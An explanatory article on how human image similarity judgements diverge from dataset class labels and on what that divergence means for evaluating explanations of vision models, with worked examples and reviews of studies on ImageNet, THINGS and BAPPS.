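# Human image similarity, dataset labels and the evaluation of explanations of vision models

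## What do similarity, labels and explanations mean for a vision model?

A vision model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs information about it, usually the name of what the image shows. These networks contain millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given photograph was classified as "deer". Researchers in explainable AI therefore build methods that give reasons people can follow, such as a few training images that resemble the new one, or a map of the regions that affected the output. Many tests of these explanations take the right answer from a dataset's class labels, the category names attached to its images. People do not always group images the way the labels do, and when the two groupings differ, the choice of which to treat as right can change which explanation method scores best.

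A query photograph shows a deer standing among trees and has the label "deer". There are two candidates for its closest match. One shows a deer on open snow and is also labelled "deer". The other shows an empty forest in the same greens and browns as the query and is labelled "forest". Anyone who sorts by label must choose the snow deer. A person asked which photograph looks more like the query may well choose the forest, but will choose the snow deer if asked which shows the same kind of thing. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, use deer and forest as an example of a pair that looks alike but differs in kind, and an orchid and a sunflower as an example of the reverse, since both are flowers but look little alike. They attribute part of the conflict to the label, which reduces a whole image to a single concept. A sentence describing the query would also mention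 the trees, which it shares with the forest photograph.

If a classifier returns "deer" for the query and an explanation method presents one of the two photographs as the reason, most people would accept the snow deer. But the network may have relied on trunks and undergrowth, because most deer in its training images stood in woodland. The empty forest would then be closer to how the network reached its answer, even though it looks like an odd reason for "deer".

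### Labels, embeddings and cosine similarity

Developers train a classifier on pairs of an image x and a label y. For each image the network returns a probability for every class, and a loss function scores the probability that went to the labelled class. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −log p(y | x)

If a network gives "deer" a probability of 0.9, its loss on the query is about 0.11; at 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. Training adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the average loss. When "deer" gets 0.1, the loss is the same whether the other 0.9 goes to "elk" or to "truck". No term in the formula compares two images with each other. Brust and Denzler equate this objective with a very crude measure of similarity that assigns 1 to two identical classes and 0 to any two different ones.

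Between input and output the network turns each image into a series of lists of numbers. An embedding is such a list, used to represent the image. A common choice is the last hidden layer, one step before the output, which Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, include among the representations they compare. Two images count as similar for the model when their embeddings are close, and the most common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b with p numbers each:

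cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₚbₚ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where the length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a. With a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling b to (8, 6) doubles the dot product to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96, since cosine depends only on direction. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1.

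A model has no single similarity between two images, because the researcher chooses which layer to compare and which formula to use. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) preferred cosine because it nearly always matched human choices at least as well as the dot product. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) used the dot product on the layer before the output. Researchers can also measure distance between raw pixels, but Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that they then learn about the data and hardly anything about the model.

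### How to ask people, and how to score a model on the same task

A human similarity judgement is a person's report of which images are more alike, by look or by meaning. The most direct way to collect one is to show a participant two images and have them rate how alike they are with a number. This works only if people can put a number on a resemblance and all use the scale in the same way. Having participants choose which images are more alike avoids both problems.

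In a two-way choice, the participant sees a reference image and two candidates, and picks the candidate closer to the reference. BAPPS, a dataset of about 484,000 judgements, mainly uses this task, with a small image patch as the reference and two distorted versions of it as the candidates. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes another BAPPS task, in which people say whether a distorted patch and the original look the same or different. Both tasks measure perceptual similarity, which is how alike two images look to people, rather than whether they show the same kind of thing.

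In an odd-one-out triplet task, people see three images and choose the one least like the other two. THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports 4.7 million public triplet responses for THINGS, from 12,340 people. The three images in these triplets show quite different things, and people judge mostly by what the objects are.

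Researchers can put the same question to a model by calculation. Take the three photographs from the opening and suppose that their embeddings have these cosine similarities (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Query and empty forest | 0.71 |
| Query and snow deer | 0.62 |
| Snow deer and empty forest | 0.30 |

The query and the empty forest have the largest number, so they are the closest pair, and the model's odd one out is the remaining image, the snow deer. The model scores 1 on this triplet if the participant went by look and also left out the snow deer, and 0 if the participant went by kind and left out the empty forest. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model and the participant agree, and random guessing gives an accuracy of one third.

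This scoring treats narrow and wide margins alike. A softer version turns the similarities into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Here that gives about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, so the snow deer was the model's odd one out by only a small margin. Muttenthaler and colleagues use these probabilities when they adjust embeddings to fit human choices.

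No model can reach 100%, because people disagree with one another. Picking the odd one out is easy with cat, dog and candelabra, but harder with knife, table and candelabra. For the first THINGS judgements, researchers had 1,000 random triplets answered 25 times each. From the spread of answers, they estimated that the best attainable accuracy, or human agreement ceiling, was 67.22%, give or take about one point. A model at 50% is about halfway between guessing and this ceiling.

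People's similarity judgements also depend on the other images on the screen. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. The cart could go with the dog because both photographs show an animal, or with the canoe because both show a vehicle. When a picture of a deer accompanied the triplet, people left out the canoe. An ordinary embedding is a fixed point, so it cannot shift with context in this way. The judgements came from a task in which people saw a query image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues recast these choices as triplets with the query as context.

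Because human similarity judgements cost money, researchers also want a formula that predicts them. Such a formula is called a perceptual metric, and it computes a distance between two images that should be smaller the more alike they look to people. The simplest metrics compare pixels, but Brust and Denzler note that shifting an image by one pixel can greatly change its distances to other images, even to its own unshifted copy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) shows patches where the traditional metrics choose one candidate as the closer match and people choose the other. The paper's alternative, LPIPS, measures the distance between the images' internal activations in a deep network and is calibrated on human judgements.

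A metric that predicts one kind of judgement may not predict another. Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that the middle layers of small networks best match judgements of distorted patches, while the final layers best match judgements of THINGS triplets. The kind of image may also matter. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) questions whether features learned from natural scenes suit charts and diagrams.

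### Five kinds of explanation

Example-based explanations show training images that are supposed to be similar or relevant to the image being classified. The user has to work out how the images are similar, and may get it wrong. Poché and colleagues describe a case in which two objects are both red and round, and a person thinks the model relied on the colour when it relied on the shape. According to *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020), a user who cannot see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other.

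A prototype is a stored image or image part that a model compares new images to. Some networks use this comparison to classify images, so the answer "sparrow" depends partly on how well a patch of the new photograph matches a stored patch of wing. The explanation shows the two patches side by side.

A unit is a single neuron or a learned feature direction inside the network. Researchers typically describe a unit by collecting the images that activate it most strongly and naming what those images share, such as "wheel" or "fur". These descriptions need not concern any one prediction.

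A heatmap marks the image regions said to have driven a prediction. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) stresses that a heatmap shows where these regions are but not what about them mattered. A bright patch on a deer's flank could mean that the model used the flank's colour, texture or outline.

Counterfactual images are altered versions of an image that change the model's prediction. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines a counterfactual as the closest input that gets a different prediction, which requires choosing a distance measure. If that measure ignores human vision, people may be unable to tell the closest input from the original.

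### Faithful, plausible, useful

The empty forest and the snow deer were good explanations in different senses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, from plausibility, which is how convincing or sensible it seems to people. If the network relied on woodland, the empty forest is a faithful but implausible explanation, and the snow deer is a plausible but unfaithful one.

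Usefulness is how much an explanation helps people with a task, such as predicting what the model will do or catching its errors. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as a hypothetical case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A language model's explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers, but users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions.

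A faithful explanation can also be useful. Someone who sees the empty forest given as the reason for "deer" may guess that the classifier will get the next photograph of woodland wrong. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, base their approach on this kind of prediction, citing user studies in which explanations were useful because they helped people predict what the model would do.

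An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both, so each quality needs its own test. Hanawa and colleagues check faithfulness by replacing the trained network with one that has random weights. If a method still ranks the training images in nearly the same order, its ranking does not reflect what the trained network learned. One of their tests for plausibility is whether the top-ranked image has the class that the model predicted. Researchers disagree about how much weight plausibility deserves.

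### Why evaluators borrow the dataset's annotations

Researchers can check a classifier's answer against the label, but they have no equivalent reference for checking an explanation. That reference would have to describe how the model reached its answer, and anyone who already had such a description would not need the explanation.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is accurate just by looking at it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, attributes this to the fact that either the model or the explanation method may be flawed. A heatmap that highlights the background behind the deer could come from a good method applied to a flawed model, or from a flawed method applied to a good model, and it would look the same in both cases.

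Studies with people are slow and expensive, and most researchers skip them. Rawal and colleagues cite a count of some 300 papers proposing explanation methods, in which about one in seven ran a user study and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Image datasets already come with class labels, and some have hand-drawn outlines of objects. *The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) describes how human annotations become a "substitutive ground truth". The evaluator takes an outline of the region that people consider important, measures how much of it the heatmap covers, and penalizes anything highlighted outside it.

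A label-based ground truth is a right answer for testing explanations that comes from class labels or other dataset annotations. It takes little effort to use and treats every explanation method alike. It also stays the same whichever model is tested. Rawal and colleagues object to this because evaluators often credit an image explanation for marking the "correct" region whether or not the model used that region. For example, if a model classifies an image as a deer because of the trees in it, a heatmap that outlines the deer gets full marks even though the model relied on the trees.

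### People, labels and models

A test of this kind can involve three comparisons, and it is easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on another. Comparing people with labels shows how closely human similarity judgements follow the dataset's categories, without involving a model. Ordinary classification accuracy compares models with labels, and a label-based test of explanations adds the explanation method to that comparison. Comparing people with models shows whether people also judge images that are close in the embedding to be similar.

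In the invented triplet, the empty forest is the odd one out by label, because the other two images are both labeled "deer". By the embedding calculation, the odd one out is the snow deer, which is also the choice of a participant who goes by appearance. The embedding is therefore correct when scored against this participant's choice but not when scored against the labels.

Label accuracy and agreement with human similarity judgements also diverge in real measurements. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the accuracy of a wide range of models on ImageNet, the standard dataset of labelled photographs for training and testing classifiers. They then gave the models two odd-one-out tasks. In the first, the answers came from the superclasses of CIFAR-100, another labelled dataset, which group its classes into broader families. ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with success on this task. In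 the second, the answers were human choices from THINGS, and the correlation was 0.099, close to zero. The three images in each THINGS triplet come from different categories, so a rule based only on whether images share a class can't determine the answer, yet people still find one pair closer than the others. The models date from 2022, but the result is enough to show that label accuracy shouldn't be used as a stand-in for agreement with people without checking.

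Agreement among models is also no substitute for human judgement. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) compared the judgements of human and machine classifiers and found the machines closer to one another than to the humans. The researchers suspected that shared training labels or network designs were the cause, so they retrained the classifiers with different labels and then with different designs. The machines still resembled each other more than they resembled people.

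## Why do people and labels disagree about which images belong together?

People and class labels sometimes disagree about which images belong together because a label is wrong, and annotators can fix those labels. The other causes remain even when every label is correct, because a class label names a single kind of thing, while people can compare images in many ways.

### One kind, at one level of detail

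Dataset labels make any two classes equally different, but people see some classes as more alike than others, and their labelling mistakes reflect this. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, observe that a tiger in ImageNet is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player".

Labels also depend on how finely a dataset divides its classes. The commonly used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including the Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe these two snakes as nearly identical to non-experts. A dataset with a single class for snakes would have put their photographs together. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found no difference in look or meaning between the images in ImageNet's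 separate "sunglass" and "sunglasses" classes, or between those in its "laptop" and "notebook" classes.

Even at a better level of detail, a label gives only one name to an image that fits many. Barz and Denzler (2020) give the example of a painting of a woman at a castle window in *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era*. It shows a maid, who is also a woman and a person, as well as a sunlit room, somebody daydreaming and a melancholy mood. Someone looking for similar pictures could want any of these, and an image alone rarely shows which. Image search researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a program can extract from an image and what the image means to a particular user.

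### Unlike members and lookalikes

Images in one class can look very different, like the deer in the woods and the deer in the snow. The philosopher Nelson Goodman makes this point with letters in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). A small a looks more like a small d than like a capital A, even though a and A are the same letter. Goodman found no visible feature common to all a's, and suspected that the best anyone can say is that they are alike in being a's.

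Things can also look like members of a class without belonging to it. In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) collected about 700 images of lookalikes: toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances. They added about 500 images of the real thing, in 16 categories such as dog, snake and airplane. People see both that a toy dog represents a dog and that it isn't one, but a single label can record only one of those facts. The annotators who worked with Volkov and colleagues repeatedly had to ask whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and the team eventually added a separate tag for toys, drawings and other imitations.

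Cohen and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in the same embedding space, so cosine similarity can compare the two. For each image, they checked which of two phrases was closer, for example "a photo of a real dog" or "an image of an object that looks like a dog". The best pair of phrases sorted 81% of the images correctly, compared with about 58% for calling every image a lookalike. They then subtracted the average embedding of real images from the average embedding of lookalikes, leaving out the category under test, and used only the resulting direction to sort the images, which got 88% right. They tried several cut-offs and reported the best result, so 88% may be a slight overestimate. Even so, CLIP's embedding seems to contain more information about whether an object is real than the comparison with phrases reveals.

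### Several objects under one label

Many photographs show more than one thing. One ImageNet photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a mobile phone, a desk, a sweatshirt and a window shade, all of which are ImageNet classes. A person looking for a similar photograph might well pick one of another cluttered desk, whatever its label.

An image's label may not name the object that stands out most. To build ImageNet, researchers searched the internet for images of a class and then asked people whether each image contained an object of that class. A photograph containing both a mouse and a desk could therefore be labeled "mouse" or "desk", depending on which search found it.

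Beyer and colleagues found that classifiers can learn these habits. In the class "desktop computer", 87% of the images also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. A model that recognised everything in these images and picked one of the correct names at random would match the ImageNet label only about 30% of the time. Two of the best classifiers of 2020 matched it 71% of the time, which Beyer and colleagues take as evidence that the classifiers had learned which of several correct names ImageNet tends to use.

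Estimates of how many images show several classes vary between audits. Volkov and colleagues report 33.3%, while the four earlier audits they list range from 11.0% to 21.6%. They attribute the difference to their more thorough labelling. Their annotators first marked every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels wide. The team then noticed that the answers depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing.

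### How many labels are wrong?

Some labels are mistakes. Beyer and colleagues show a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Each label seems plausible until you see the better one, and the original annotators judged each proposed class on its own. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) instead gave annotators a short list of candidate labels for each of 10,000 images, ten from each class, and had them choose one label for each distinct object. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, describe an audit that found groups of identical photographs in which every copy had a different label.

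Northcutt and colleagues looked for errors in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images normally used for testing. An algorithm compared the labels with a trained model's predictions and flagged 5,440 possible errors. Five crowd workers then examined each flagged image and reported whether they saw the given class, the class the algorithm suggested, both or neither. In 2,916 cases, fewer than three of the five supported the given label. That is 5.8% of the validation set, but workers checked only the flagged images, so the true share must be higher if the algorithm missed any errors. A majority agreed on the suggested replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916. In another 597, most workers saw both classes, so those images needed two labels instead of one.

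Volkov and colleagues instead had seven trained annotators go through the entire validation set, with suggestions from models. They put the share of incorrect labels at about 12%. Their counts break down as follows:

| Result of the re-annotation | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class present, original label correct | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes present, original label among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
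| One class present, original label wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes present, original label not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class present | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows make up the 12%. This figure is uncertain, because Kisel and colleagues estimate about 20% and the annotators in the 2026 audit were not wildlife experts. In a case study of difficult images where the model GPT-4o disagreed with them, the annotators accepted its answer, or added it to their own, about half the time.

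A test of whether two images share a class relies on two labels. If 12% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, about 23% of pairs contain at least one wrong label (1 − 0.88²). Many explanation methods use training images, but the audits that used people concentrated on the validation set. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* argues that the validation set is enough to reveal systematic problems, because the same procedure produced the training and validation sets. Volkov and colleagues point to differences in content between the two sets but make no claim about the training labels.

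### What better labels would leave unchanged

Correcting a label can even increase disagreement with people who judge images by appearance. One photograph in the validation set was labeled "Saharan horned viper" until Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder". The new label is right, but it separates the photograph from the horned vipers it closely resembles.

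The labels on the photographs of the deer, the snow deer and the empty forest are correct, but people who judge by appearance will still disagree with them. Listing every object helps with crowded scenes, since two photographs of desks can then share a keyboard and a phone. But this replaces a single label with a different kind of annotation, and someone must still decide how much a shared window shade should count. The 2026 audit leaves that decision to annotators, who mark some objects as dominant.

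Logic also prevents any scheme with one label per image from reproducing human similarity judgements. If one image shares a label with a second, and the second shares it with a third, then the first and third must share it too. Resemblance doesn't carry over like this. The psychologist Amos Tversky gives an example in *Features of Similarity* (1977). Jamaica is like Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was like Russia in its politics, but Jamaica is not like Russia. Similarly, the query deer resembles the snow deer because both are deer, and it resembles the empty forest because the settings are alike, but the snow deer and the forest have little in common.

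### Similar in what respect?

Goodman argued that "similar" means little until someone says in what respect. Counting shared properties doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that belonging to any group of things counts as a property. In a world with three things, any two of them share exactly two properties: belonging to that pair and belonging to the whole trio. In a larger world, the count is again the same for every pair. Some properties must therefore matter more than others, and which ones matter depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about whose it is.

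Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected more than a million similarity judgements and told annotators which aspect to compare in nearly all of them. Annotators saw three computer-generated images and chose the odd one out for that aspect, such as lighting, pose or background. The paper's opening example shows a statue of a cow with four possible matches, and the best match depends on the aspect.

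Annotators did not fully agree even when told which aspect to compare. On triplets that the team had designed to be difficult, two randomly chosen annotators would agree 67.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. LPIPS, which returns the same distance whatever the aspect, matched a random annotator 46.2% of the time. Leaving the aspect unstated therefore explains only some of the disagreement between people and a metric.

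### Tversky's contrast model

Tversky described each object as a set of features and proposed a formula, the contrast model, for how people combine them:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here S(a, b) is the similarity of object a to object b, and A and B are their sets of features. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures a set's salience, meaning how much it stands out in the comparison. The non-negative weights θ, α and β set how much each of these three sets counts, in that order. Shared features increase similarity, and features that only one object has reduce it.

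The three photographs show how a change of weights can reverse the preferred match. Suppose that each feature has one weight for a person who goes by look and another for a person who goes by kind (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Photographs that have it | Weight by look | Weight by kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | Query, snow deer | 2 | 8 |
| Trees | Query, empty forest | 3 | 1 |
| Greens and browns | Query, empty forest | 3 | 1 |
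| Snow | Snow deer | 2 | 1 |

Let θ be 1, let α and β be 0.5, and let f add up the weights. When the images are judged by look, the query and the forest share features with a total weight of 6, and only the query has the deer, which has a weight of 2. Their similarity is 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5. The query and the snow deer share only the deer, so their similarity is 2 − 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = −2, and the forest is the better match. When the same images are judged by kind, their features stay the same but the weights change. The forest now scores 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −2 and the snow deer scores 8 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 6.5, so the snow deer is the better match.

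In Tversky's experiments, changing the other options was enough to shift such weights. Participants chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky argued that features matter more when they help to sort the objects being compared, and that Norway makes Sweden part of a Nordic pair. The average shift across 20 such comparisons was much smaller, at 9 percentage points.

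People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. When one group was asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. Tversky concluded that people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. People may therefore group the same images differently when they choose the closest match than when they choose the odd one out.

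### Distances that change with context

Tversky took findings like these as evidence against treating similarity as a distance between points, which is how embeddings represent it. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky offered a way to keep distances in 1986. As Born and colleagues summarise his work, distances can predict human judgements very well if the weight of each dimension may change with the context. A simplified version with two dimensions is:

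distance = w₁ × (difference in kind) + w₂ × (difference in setting)

Suppose the forest differs from the query by 1 in kind and 0 in setting, and the snow deer by 0 in kind and 1 in setting. With w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8, the forest is at distance 0.2 and the snow deer at 0.8, so the forest is closer. Swapping the weights makes the snow deer closer. Class labels are like giving kind all the weight and counting every difference in kind as equally large.

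Born and colleagues applied the idea to modern embeddings by training a small network that sets the weights based on the context image. Their model improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version that ignored the context.

### Looking like one thing and being another

A 1989 experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips suggests that classification involves more than similarity with the right weights. He asked people about a round object about three inches across, between a US quarter and an ordinary pizza in size. People judged the object more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza. The usual explanation is that quarters come in one fixed size, while anyone can make a small pizza. People used their knowledge of how much each category can vary to decide what the object was, but they didn't need it to judge resemblance.

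Both answers came from people, so similarity and category can conflict even without a dataset, and neither answer has to be a mistake. Someone can judge that a lifelike statue of a deer looks more like the query image than a distant, half-hidden animal does, and still know that only the animal is a deer. A label can therefore be correct even if it conflicts with people's similarity judgements or the images in its class don't look alike.

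The separation is not complete, because categories also influence similarity. Tversky wrote that people use similarity to form categories, and that the categories they adopt then change what seems similar. Before the test with Austria, he had other participants divide the same four countries into two pairs. When the set included Poland, 60% paired Austria with Sweden, but when Norway replaced Poland, 96% paired Austria with Hungary. The similarity choices moved in the same direction as these groupings.

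This is only indirect evidence that grouping changes similarity, because replacing one country could have affected the two judgements separately. The participants also made their own groups, so the result does not show that ImageNet's classes influence people who have never seen the dataset. But many class labels are everyday words such as "laptop" and "pier", and people already know those categories when they compare two photographs. So their similarity judgements are not entirely independent of the labels, even when they see no labels.

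## How large is the gap, and do models trained on labels inherit it?

The size of the gap between people's similarity judgments and class labels depends on how researchers structure the labels, so no single number describes it. People can rank thousands of pairs of images from most to least alike, but two labels can only match or differ. Researchers therefore have to add structure to the labels, such as a tree of related words, before they can compare the two.

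### People against labels

Brust and Denzler tested whether the classes in CIFAR-100 that are similar in meaning also look similar. They took the meanings of the 100 classes from WordNet, a database that links English nouns by "is a" relations, so that a deer is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. They calculated similarity in meaning with five formulas, the simplest of which counts the steps from one noun to the other. For visual similarity, they used two measures of pixel difference, a measure of structural similarity, a summary of scene layout called GIST, and the rate at which trained classifiers confused two classes. They then averaged the five measures of each kind and compared how the two averages ranked the pairs of classes. The rank correlation was 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

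For comparison, they scored the same-or-different rule that the labels alone provide, which gives each pair a 1 or a 0. Its correlation was 0.17, close to the highest it could reach. Only 100 of the 10,000 pairs match a class with itself, so even if all 100 belong at the top, such a rule can't correlate with a full ranking at much more than 0.17. The labels therefore separated same-class pairs from the rest about as well as they could, but they left the other 9,900 pairs unordered. WordNet orders those pairs, but its order was only loosely related to how similar the classes looked. The three strongest conflicts between the two all paired "forest" with an animal.

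The 0.23 is weak evidence about people, though. Brust and Denzler collected no human judgements, and they avoided the measures that best predict such judgements because people may not separate how things look from what they mean. Their five visual measures also correlated weakly with one another, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.89 among the five WordNet formulas, so a different choice of visual measures could have given a noticeably different result.

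People rely heavily on categories when they judge how similar objects are. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) used the judgements of 16 people who had arranged 92 photographs of objects on a screen, with similar objects close together. The participants chose their own criteria for similarity. All but one reported grouping the objects by category, and most used shape and colour only within the groups. The objects fell into four main clusters: humans, other animals, natural objects and manmade objects.

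The researchers then tried to predict these distances. Fifteen other people named categories and visual features for the images, and another 14 checked which names applied to which image. Each name became a yes-or-no dimension, such as "animal" or "eye". The researchers fitted a weight for each dimension on 84 images, predicted the distances among the remaining eight, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every pair. They did the same with the layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, two ImageNet classifiers from 2012 and 2014. The model built from all the categories came close to the human agreement ceiling and beat every layer of both networks. Adding the networks' last layers to the categories did not improve the predictions.

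This result limits the claim that labels fail to capture human similarity, but Jozwik and colleagues did not test a dataset's labels. Their categories ranged from "great dane" to "organism", and they fitted the weights to human judgements. When they used only the most specific names, which are the closest to ImageNet's classes, the model failed to predict the judgements. The failure may be partly technical, because a name that fits only one or two of the 92 images gives little basis for predicting new ones. The photographs also showed single objects on a plain grey background, so participants could not match a deer to a forest by its setting. Categories can explain much of human similarity when they cover several levels and are suitably weighted, but a single label per image gives only one level and no weights.

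### Models on everyday objects

A network trained on labels could match human similarity judgments better than the labels do, because it also learns from the images. Brust and Denzler found some sign of this, as the classifiers' confusions correlated with WordNet similarity at 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the same-or-different rule. The networks had therefore learned relations between classes that the labels did not contain. Comparing networks with human choices tests the idea more directly.

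THINGS makes this possible on a large scale. The first set contained 1.46 million responses from 5,301 crowd workers, who saw random combinations of photographs, with one photograph per kind of object. Guessing gives a score of one third, and the human agreement ceiling is about 67%.

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no relation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with these answers. To find what did affect agreement, they compared networks that differed in only one respect. How often networks agreed with people varied substantially with the loss function when the design was the same. It was about the same across designs that shared a loss function, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied a lot. The number of learned parameters also had no visible effect. The results were similar on two smaller datasets, in each of which 20 people had arranged photographs on a screen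 (118 photographs in one, 144 in the other).

Training data also mattered. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested networks trained on images paired with text, and one very large classifier trained on JFT-3B, a labelled dataset much larger and more varied than ImageNet. These networks made almost no errors on triplets where people could be expected to agree almost unanimously, while the ImageNet networks still made many, so disagreement among people can't account for all of the ImageNet networks' errors. The JFT classifier also learned from labels, so training on labels doesn't have to produce such errors. The variety of the images and labels seems to matter too.

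More data did not close the gap. The image-and-text networks were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but even after the researchers adjusted the embeddings to fit human answers, these networks and the JFT classifier all scored between 60% and 61.5% on new images. The networks represented food and animals well but did worse on objects that people group as sporting or royal.

### Better classifiers and perceptual similarity

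BAPPS measures something much narrower than THINGS. Its patches are 64 by 64 pixels, so that raters attend to fine local changes instead of what the picture shows. The distortions include noise, blur, compression and the output of image-processing programs. Five people answered each trial in the test set.

A network's score on a trial is the share of raters who agree with it. If four of the five raters chose the left patch, a network that also chooses it gets 0.8, and one that chooses the right patch gets 0.2. The perceptual score is the average over all trials, multiplied by 100. Guessing gives 50. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) gives 73.9 as the human upper bound. But in the paper's simulation, distances that always matched the majority's choice scored about 80, so 73.9 looks more like an individual rater's score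 than a hard limit.

Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on ImageNet and found that perceptual scores first rose with accuracy and then fell. The best scores came from networks that classified 20% to 40% of ImageNet images correctly. ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 52.0% and a perceptual score of 68.5. EfficientNet-B5 was more accurate, at 66.3%, but had a lower perceptual score, 67.2. Both scored below AlexNet, the oldest of these networks, which scored 68.9. Among standard networks beyond the peak, the correlation between accuracy and perceptual score was −0.84. Stopping ResNet-200's training after the first few passes through the images raised its perceptual score from 67.6 to 69.5.

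The pattern is clear, but the differences are small. A network with random weights already scores 64.3, about 60% of the way from guessing to the human figure. Trained networks all score within a few points above that.

Fine-grained labels are a plausible cause. A network trained to separate 1,000 classes, some of which look nearly identical, may rely on details that matter little to overall appearance. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a 6-layer and a 200-layer network on random subsets of 50 to 900 ImageNet classes. Using fewer classes reduced the deeper network's disadvantage but did not eliminate it. They also tried other distance formulas, compared the networks layer by layer, and measured how strongly the networks reacted to distortions. None of these explained the pattern, and they did not identify its cause.

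Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023), in *The challenge of representation learning*, studied whole photographs. Their data covered 3,000 pairs of ImageNet images judged by 480 people, with 30 observations per pair. Participants saw several pairs at a time and picked the most and the least similar, and an algorithm converted these choices into a score between 0 and 1 for each pair. The researchers computed cosine similarities for the same pairs at each convolutional and fully connected layer of 26 networks published between 2012 and 2019.

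The best match came from a layer of GoogLeNet, a 2015 network, whose similarities had a rank correlation of 0.774 with the human scores. GoogLeNet classifies 66.3% of ImageNet images correctly, while the most accurate network in the comparison classifies 79.6% correctly. Across this and four related datasets, the networks that best predicted human responses tended to have medium accuracy. Günther and colleagues do not report a ceiling based on agreement between people, so 0.774 could be close to the highest attainable correlation or well below it. It is also the highest result from hundreds of layers tested on the same pairs, so it is slightly inflated.

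One of those related datasets does not depend on what participants take "similar" to mean. Another 750 people saw the same pairs, one image straight after the other, and pressed a button to report whether the two were identical. People usually take longer to say that two images differ when they look alike. The best layer's similarities correlated at only 0.231 with these response times, which shows that a network's fit to ratings can be much better than its fit to other signs of similarity. Response times vary for many reasons other than similarity, so the low correlation doesn't show that the networks misrepresented how the images looked.

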